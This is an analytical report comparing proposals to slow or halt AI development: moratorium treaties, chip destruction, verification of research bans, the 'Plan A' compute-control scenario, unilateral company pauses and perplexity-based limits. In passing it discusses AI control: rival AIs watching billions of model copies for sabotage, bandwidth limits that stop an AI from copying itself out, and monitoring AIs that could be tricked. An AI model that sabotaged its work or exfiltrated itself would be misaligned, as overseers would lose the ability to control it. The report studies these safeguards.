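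Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium would have many drawbacks. The world would lose any benefits of more advanced AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would lose a great deal of money. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race is more likely to end in tyranny, because ten people or fewer might control the first obedient superintelligence. This argument is fair when the alternative is a race, but less persuasive against a plan that also restrains the race and monitors fewer people.

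The permission to keep running existing models is now harder to justify. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that these models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true. A treaty signed now would have to cover what the best existing models do as well as the training of new ones, and compliance would be much harder to check. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would happen if governments waited.

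### Building the switch before using it

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for a moratorium does not yet exist, and they sketch a gradual route that begins with hotlines, joint declarations and confidential reports on large systems. Two members of the same team, Barnett and Scher, had made a similar proposal in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), which separated the ability to halt AI from the decision to do it. They call the ability an Off Switch, meaning the chip monitoring, laws and institutions that would let countries stop on demand. Even someone who isn't worried about alignment might want one, for example to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

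A country could agree to build an Off Switch without agreeing to a halt, which makes it a much easier first step. But somebody would then have to judge case by case when to use it, which a fixed limit is supposed to avoid, and there may be no clear warning before it is too late.

Barnett and Scher compared their "Off Switch and Halt" scenario with three others: an American national project to win the race, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They rated the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for lock-in. They rated the national project as high-risk for everything except misuse. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low rating for war seems optimistic given a treaty that allows air strikes on data centres. They also say that the halt would be difficult to bring about and is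 not a complete strategy, since people would still have to solve alignment while it lasted.

A third version is Plan S, an international shutdown described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A and includes Plan S as an alternative, which it describes in less detail and with an open ending. One of its writers has said that the group considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Supporters disagree about how long the shutdown should last. Some would stop for three to five years at first and then resume slowly, while others want a shutdown of more than 25 years.

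One reader of *AI 2040* suggested using the 25 years to raise human intelligence, arguing that nobody should make an irreversible decision while drunk or tired, and that humanity may now be in a comparable state. The AI Futures Project replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by that much would almost certainly take over thirty years, and that smarter people might just build superintelligence faster. The first point seems right, but the second seems weaker because smarter people would presumably also be better at seeing the danger.

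### Destroying the chips

One reader proposed a stricter version of the moratorium, in which the United States, its allies and China would destroy much of the existing stock of AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, then disperse the engineers so that their knowledge is lost. Governments would then only have to check that nobody was building a new chip factory. Such factories are enormous and take years to build, so this looks much easier than checking what every researcher is working on.

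Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and decided against it. The main benefit would be a longer breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement. A government with monitored chips could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Without any chips, it might need a decade or more to build a chip industry, and others would see it happening. But the world would lose every useful service that runs on the chips, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring can work well enough that destroying them is unnecessary.

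Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about covert projects. Under Plan A, a country that hid 100,000 chips would gain little advantage, because other countries would have vastly more computing power and better AI. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the hidden ones might be the most powerful computer in the world. They could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days. Kokotajlo imagined such a project in 2040, after ten years of secret work had made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient, while governments were still arguing about how to restart AI safely. A hundred-day training run would then be equivalent to roughly 10^28 to 10^29 operations at today's efficiency.

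He did not think the answer was obvious. Chips wear out, and a covert project could not easily replace them once the factories were gone. But it might keep many of them running for years, since companies often retire working chips because better ones have come out. The choice depends a good deal on how many chips a country could hide before the destruction began. If inspectors could find nearly all of them, dismantling the industry would make cheating very slow, but if they missed 100,000, it would give the cheating country an advantage.

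### Checking a ban on research

Limits on chips will eventually fail if training methods keep improving. If they improve threefold every year, in five years 16 H100s could do what takes nearly 4,000 today. Sudden advances are worse because they come without warning. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty therefore bans research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into spreading training across many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. This ban makes the moratorium less simple, because officials would have to judge whether a new idea brought the world significantly closer to superintelligence, whereas anyone can check a number of operations.

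*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help governments enforce such a ban. The methods target three kinds of violator: a state running a secret project, a known organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and independent researchers acting out of conviction.

Known companies are the easiest to watch. Inspectors could work in their offices permanently, as they already do at American nuclear plants, and could require monitoring software on employees' computers. An AI could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect most trade secrets as long as nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in every large training run they approved, so a team that secretly invented a better technique on a few hidden chips could not use it on a large monitored cluster without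 revealing it.

Secret projects are harder to find, and Scher expects informers and ordinary spying to work best against them. He suggests offering informers asylum for themselves and their families, and cash rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers and run sting operations. He also lists lie detectors, but scientists have not shown that they work reliably, so a failed test could only justify further investigation.

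The draft treaty's biggest gap is small experiments, because it lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without inspection. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The gap is less serious than this suggests, because many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones, and a secret researcher would have trouble telling which ideas would work at scale.

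The law would also deter most people from frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, methods would improve about as much in ten years as they now do in one. The number of people to monitor is manageable, probably in the tens of thousands.

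All of this assumes that research needs human researchers. Once AI can do most of the work, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be no disillusioned employee to report it. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only systems running on chips they know about.

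The ban would severely restrict scientists. Researchers in neighbouring fields might have to register their plans, submit papers for approval before publishing, answer questions from foreign officials and work in secure rooms without their phones. Those who broke the rules could go to prison. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials might draw the ban's boundaries badly. Safety research could easily suffer, since a better understanding of how a model works may also help someone build a stronger one.

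The AI Futures Project has a related worry that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. One critic of Plan A replied that secrecy is worth this drawback, because AI has advanced largely through people sharing ideas freely. His main example is Google's publication of the transformer, which supports his point because OpenAI and Anthropic both built their businesses on it.

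Secrecy creates another difficulty if someone finds a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Under the draft treaty, governments would report accidental discoveries to the technical body, which must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Another commenter, discussing a similar arrangement, asked what would then keep the deal stable, since each government could secretly use the new method and would suspect the other of doing so. The critic thought this arrangement would still be better than publishing the method, but put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent. On that view, the ban has to prevent the discovery, because afterwards everyone's safety would depend on two rival governments choosing not to use it.

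## Slow development under international control of compute

Some people who fear a race to superintelligence want to slow AI development rather than stop it, with governments using their control over chips to hold it to a pace that people can follow. The most detailed version of this proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Plan A describes what the group thinks the United States and China should do instead.

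### Why chips are the lever

Plan A, like a moratorium, relies on chips because inspectors can find them far more easily than new methods. Developers also need many more chips than they used to. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, notes that the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase.

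The two governments also have power over the few companies that make the chips. Astral Codex Ten points out that the designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the factories, such as those of TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments could therefore order the whole industry to sell only to licensed customers. Most of the existing chips are also in the two countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

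### Plan A in order

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the United States makes a deal with China in 2029. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. China agrees partly because it is behind and would benefit from a deal that forces the two countries to stay level. Both countries declare where their chips are and let each other inspect them. As hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan, the world then stops training new models while negotiators settle the details. Data centres keep running existing models.

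Training resumes at inspected sites, on the condition that companies publish their research. Anyone can read how a company designs and trains its models, and can follow a running record of what its research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations stay private. So do the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights could run the model without supervision. Each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and everyone can see what each country has allowed.

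Once companies can read each other's methods, dozens of them in several countries catch up with the leaders. The United States and China jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. Most of the improvement comes from adding chips, because the governments hold back new methods.

By 2035 the world has top-expert-level AI, which matches or beats the best human specialists in every field but is not far beyond them. The governments pause development at that level. Billions of copies work on alignment and other problems inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them for signs of sabotage. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself over them. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live comfortably on a dividend from the AI economy.

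The pause could continue if alignment were still unsolved. In the scenario, researchers solve it, and around 2040 governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The group recommends Plan A, but its members put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted the plan. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

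### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody has large numbers of undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-technology way to begin, in which inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras so they would notice if anyone removed some. Later, the chips could report their own locations.

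Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder. Like the draft treaty for a moratorium, Plan A would restrict companies to slow connections between chips. Racks (cabinets of chips) that train a model together must repeatedly exchange adjustments to its weights. If each rack could send 10 megabytes a second, and the model had a trillion weights with one byte per adjustment, a single full exchange would take more than a day. A speed limit is probably not enough on its own, because some training methods need far less communication, although it is unclear how well they would work on the largest models.

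MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an additional check. Devices on the cables record everything that enters and leaves, and the operator commits to that record before knowing which parts inspectors will examine. Inspectors then pick random samples and repeat the work on an isolated computer to see whether the results match. They need to repeat only a small share of it. If they rechecked one computation in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching an operator who ran a thousand forbidden ones, and a 99 per cent chance of catching one who ran five thousand.

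The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of Plan A. This is cheap for an industry whose largest American companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, by the Carnegie Endowment's count. But the technology isn't ready, and developing it would take another one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Plan A also calls for inspectors to wipe the racks' memory regularly, so that a company can't slowly build up the results of secret training. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

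### How large a secret project could be

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres that governments could declare. The group estimates that authorities would miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and Plan A is designed to work even if someone uses those chips to cheat.

In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric power station. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them doing AI research, so the open projects would have 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one. If China had 8 per cent of the world's chips before the deal, the hidden project would use about 3 per cent of China's stock. That is twice the share the group expects to go untraced, which makes this a fairly demanding test. The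 group estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very quickly.

This estimate could easily be wrong, but Kokotajlo argues that such an error would not be a reason to race. If 500,000 chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could do it in a few months with their much larger data centres, and the present situation would be even more dangerous than it looks. He is right that the possibility of a fast covert project is a poor argument for racing, but it would be a reasonable argument for a stricter deal, since Plan A would fail if small projects could move that fast.

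The number of chips China already has is also uncertain, and *ChinaTalk's How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as an unanswered question despite its importance to American policy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. The difference between the high and low estimates is more than twice the size of the project under the power station, so American officials checking a Chinese declaration today could miss a project of that size without making an unusual mistake.

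### Threatening to destroy the data centres

If the deal collapsed, companies would still have all the chips they had added under it, so they would race much faster than before the deal. Plan A therefore gives each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo described two ways for the United States and China to give each other control over new compute. New American chips could need regular codes from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips could need codes from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If American troops moved to seize a Chinese data centre in Canada, its staff would presumably destroy the chips to prevent their capture. Both countries would then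 have roughly the stock of chips they had before the deal.

Plan A resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, an idea put forward in 2025 by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They argued that a state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project by quietly corrupting the training or, if necessary, bombing the data centre. In their view, the major powers are already in this position, so deterrence needs no treaty, and each country relies on its own spies, hackers and missiles. Plan A would make the same vulnerability part of an agreement. Published research would help rivals see when to act, and they could act without killing anyone.

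An attack on a data centre could lead to a wider war. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and Kokotajlo thinks a Chinese missile strike there could easily start a world war. The codes and the foreign sites are meant to reduce this risk, although he accepts that a war would still be possible. The foreign sites also raise political problems. *Mowshowitz's Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if China chose Canada as a soft target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would want the money and the influence. A country like Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, might ask for part ownership.

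A country might also be unwilling to carry out its threat, as Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. If governments reasoned the same way about data centres, they would leave a cheater's chips alone, because the cheater would destroy theirs in return.

If the United States broke the deal in the late 2030s, China could destroy the new American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and join the race. Destruction would also weaken China's relative position, because the United States would by then have a little less than twice China's compute under Plan A, but ten times as much if only the older chips were left. To prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which Davidson expects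 to make up most of the physical economy by then.

Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high, so that nobody threatens to destroy data centres over a dispute such as a tariff. He thinks a government would accept the cost if it were about to lose all its power. If it weren't frightened enough to act, he argues, the risk would probably be moderate, and the world would still have gained several years of careful work. His inference about the risk seems too hopeful, because a government might hesitate when the danger was great but the evidence was unclear.

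Hesitation matters because a country might have only a few days to respond after another starts a secret advance and before that advance becomes decisive. Davidson worries that the cheater could use those days to copy its best model elsewhere or send troops to protect its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. He also raises the possibility of letting AI systems order the destruction of data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but one false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

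False alarms are also more likely than with nuclear weapons. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan observes that radar can detect missiles in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

### Fewer chips, or a single project

Davidson tentatively prefers the reverse of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve gradually through better methods. If the deal collapsed, a country that wanted to race would have to spend years building more chips, so the race would start more slowly. A commenter in a discussion with the AI Futures Project supports a similar plan and thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

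Kokotajlo calls fixing the supply of compute a very reasonable alternative to Plan A. His main objection is that governments can't make people forget a method the way they can destroy a data centre. Spare chips also help with safety, because the safest way to build an AI might need ten times as much compute. Companies under Plan A would have enough after a year or two of growth, while companies with a fixed supply would fall far behind if they used that approach. He also suspects that unfamiliar methods are more likely to break existing alignment techniques than larger versions of familiar models are.

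Davidson accepts much of this, and adds that better methods would leak to covert projects more easily than chips would. But he points out that governments could start with fewer chips and add more later, while starting with more and cutting back would mean destroying extremely valuable data centres that people had come to depend on. This is a good reason to begin with his version if nobody yet knows which is safer.

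Other proposals would replace the competing companies with a single international project. Researchers at Forethought have suggested modeling it on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members received votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with a majority. The US share fell as more countries joined, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An AI project like this might give the United States enough control to make joining worthwhile, and give its allies access to the technology and some say over its use.

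One joint project would be easier to inspect than dozens of separate ones, and its managers could slow down without losing to another member. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and set up a rival in 1971. If China did the same with AI, the race would continue between two blocs. A project that included China would avoid this, but a few officials might then control the world's only advanced AI. The AI Futures Project wants many companies at the frontier for this reason.

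### Surveillance, open research and fallible regulators

The same critic objects that governments could use the equipment for checking AI use to read the traffic as well. If most work and politics eventually involve AI, a government with that access could follow nearly everything people do. Plan A includes some privacy guarantees. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run services that reliably keep no record of what customers type, and another 100 million could run services with a weaker guarantee. Up to 100 billion could run without any guarantee, so only about a thousandth of the total would have one. A government that broke these guarantees would face no penalty comparable to the threat to the data centres.

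Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, because fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. He also said that Plan A would still work fairly well with a much larger private share. That change seems clearly worth making, but it would not stop the governments in charge from adopting the inspections and dropping the privacy rules, as another commenter expects them to do. Cryptography might eventually let a company prove what its chips had done without showing anyone the contents, but producing such a proof can currently take a million times as much computing as the work itself.

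Publishing all research creates a different risk. If someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with a few thousand chips, every covert project would learn of it when regulators did. The group proposes relying on more chips instead of new methods, so there is less to leak, and keeping the weights private. In its default forecast, top-expert-level AI becomes superintelligence in two months, so a stolen or published model at that level would be extremely dangerous.

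Openness has large benefits too. A company gains little from racing to find a better method if its rivals can read about it the next day. It would also have trouble hiding an attempt to train a model to favour its owners. Cheating at an inspected site would be harder because rivals and foreign governments could read a public record continuously, while an auditor who came once a month would miss what happened between visits. These are good arguments for publishing what companies do, but weaker ones for publishing every dangerous method, since a cheater could take a banned method from the public record and use it at once.

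Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. A company might present a risky project as harmless alignment research, and officials might not know enough to recognize the danger. Plan A gives officials more time and information, and rival companies would have a reason to point out flaws in each other's safety claims. Kokotajlo says that anyone who finds this inadequate should support a full shutdown. Nate Soares of MIRI finds it inadequate. In Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, Soares predicts that people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, but he also thinks that attempting Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to shut AI down.

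Regulators in different countries would also disagree. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on an AI that keeps learning after its release, which would make the usual pre-release safety tests unreliable. Chinese officials see no problem, but American officials want a ban, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until both countries agree to one. The critic asks why any government would give a rival such power over its economy without first agreeing on how to settle disputes. Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, and that bargaining with good information is still better than the present situation. That may be true, but governments would probably want a written procedure before signing.

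### How far governments have gone

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A dialogue is far from an agreement to inspect each other's data centres, and both countries have reasons to be wary of such an agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the features most likely to attract China, such as access to American methods and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable to the United States. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Kokotajlo thinks whichever country is falling behind will want a deal more, which explains why one side might propose it but not why the other would accept. To accept, the leading country would have to fear losing control of its own AI more than it valued its lead.

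On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The talks could include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both belong to the G20. Shared disclosure rules might also make inspections easier to negotiate later, but the proposal does not include a cap on compute or a register of chips.

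Governments could prepare for inspections without waiting for a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government's AI testing centre and the industry jointly develop inspection equipment and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. This work would be useful under a moratorium or Plan A, and would test the proposed checks before two rival powers had to rely on them.

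Huawei's growing chip business makes the negotiations more urgent, because it increases the number of chips that the United States can't trace through the companies it controls. The United States can put pressure on Nvidia and TSMC, but Huawei has its chips made in China, so American inspectors could count them only with Beijing's permission. *Epoch AI's Geopolitics of AI* tracks the spread of AI chips through customs and production data, and includes a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates that this site, one of China's largest, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best are less energy-efficient. But in December the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips were already handling a substantial share of the traffic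 for one of its models.

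## Short delays by leading companies or a single country

A moratorium and Plan A both need the United States and China to agree, which they may not do. One company, a few companies or one country could still delay on their own. Such a delay is short because rivals keep working, and its supporters disagree mostly about when to use it. Some would stop now, while others would stop just before AI becomes dangerous, which people in the field call "burning" or "spending" a lead.

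### Saving the delay for last

A company three months ahead of its closest rival can pause for about three months before the rival catches up, and it can do this only once. In *Against SURA* (October 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a late pause is worth more than an early one. Late in the race, the company's researchers could study the dangerous system itself rather than a weaker predecessor with different faults, and they would have far better AI to help them. If the company paused now, they would be studying models that will soon be obsolete, and the company would have no lead left when it reached the dangerous point.

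Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds a commercial reason. Careful training and monitoring are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it isn't about to lose its customers. He expects that if the leaders paused today, the trailing companies would catch up and take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

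Alexander would rather not rely on this plan. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. The second could gain much more time than one company acting alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stops alone can therefore pause for a few months at most before a rival catches up. If every leading American company stopped together, their nearest rival would be Chinese, and they might be able to pause for most of a year.

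The lead may also be much smaller than that when it matters. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. The company would then have to time its stop very precisely, because stopping a month too soon would use up the lead before the danger arrived, and by stopping a month too late it might already be running the dangerous system on its own servers.

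Gaining a lead also uses up time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gains a three-month lead, but its efforts to stay ahead bring dangerous AI forward by six months. Even if the company uses the whole lead for safety work, dangerous AI still arrives three months earlier than it otherwise would have. This is worthwhile only if a month close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth more than twice as much as an earlier one. It may be, but nobody has measured this.

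### The case for stopping at once

Alexander opposes a view he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As he describes it, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop whether or not its rivals do. Its employees, including those who work on alignment, should quit, and a worried country should restrict AI even if it expects other countries to race.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop and tell others to stop, and would need a very good reason to do otherwise. He accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, which he considers Alexander's best point. But he thinks that public resignations make people pay attention, and that advancing AI uses up time that everyone shares. He also doubts that a reasonable campaign for stopping would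 harm the fallback plan much.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the reasoning behind the fallback resembles the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race. Alexander's version is much more thoughtful in tone, but in both cases people who believe they are the good ones conclude that they should build dangerous AI as fast as possible. The criticism is fair, because every company can reason this way about itself, and each one that does gives the others less time. But it doesn't show what a careful company should do if careless ones will continue regardless.

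The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped capability research, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes. It would lose some of its lead but not hand the race to less careful rivals.

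A company could instead promise to stop if the others do. Irving doubts that this would be easier, because managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. His proposal has the same difficulty later, when managers have to decide whether enough rivals have followed.

Alexander is probably right that a month's pause helps technical work more if it comes late. But governments need a long time to negotiate, and an early pause might persuade them to start. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's view that developers should pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, developers would resume, as slowly as they could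 without losing.

### What the companies have offered

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but said that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI replied that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

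In September Amodei called for a slowdown. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The leading companies have agreed to develop common safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

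Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make its successors more capable. Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits.

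He proposed a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The wait would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The law would also require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that a company was shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. The charge is plausible for audits and paperwork, which a rich company can handle more easily than a new one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because a leading company would have to wait while its rivals caught up.

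### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland says the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research.

Anthropic's staff can spend those weeks looking for better methods, with help from the models they already have. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use in their draft treaty, a run that starts six weeks later could get about 14 per cent more out of the same chips. The model would be late but better than the November version, and the next model need not be late. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

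A wait before research use slows this cycle directly and recurs with every new model. The 14-day wait therefore looks more valuable than the six-week delay, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. The first three rows of the table give the AI Futures Project's median estimates, and the last gives an estimate from Scher and colleagues.

| Delay | Estimated time bought |
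|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before each new model does research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months before the same two milestones |
| The United States stops alone | About 6 months before a Chinese company catches up |

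The figures for the legal wait are generous because they assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly better models, so a company might avoid it by releasing many small upgrades. All of these estimates are very uncertain, but the first row differs greatly from the others because delays buy much more time when they restrict research as well as training.

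### Limits measured by perplexity

Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended eight days earlier.

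A language model begins its training by learning to predict text. Given part of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers usually use the logarithm of this number, also called pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens,

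log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so companies should compare their progress this way.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to stop at an agreed level until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Other measurements would supplement perplexity.

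A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap. If a company finds a way to train a better text predictor with fewer chips, it reaches the perplexity limit sooner, whereas a compute cap would let it continue. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to limit.

Comparing companies' models is hard because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's logarithms add up to 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their models score 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem much closer to a fixed limit. Engineers could largely correct this by dividing by the number of characters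 instead.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and deeper objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*. A perplexity limit might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

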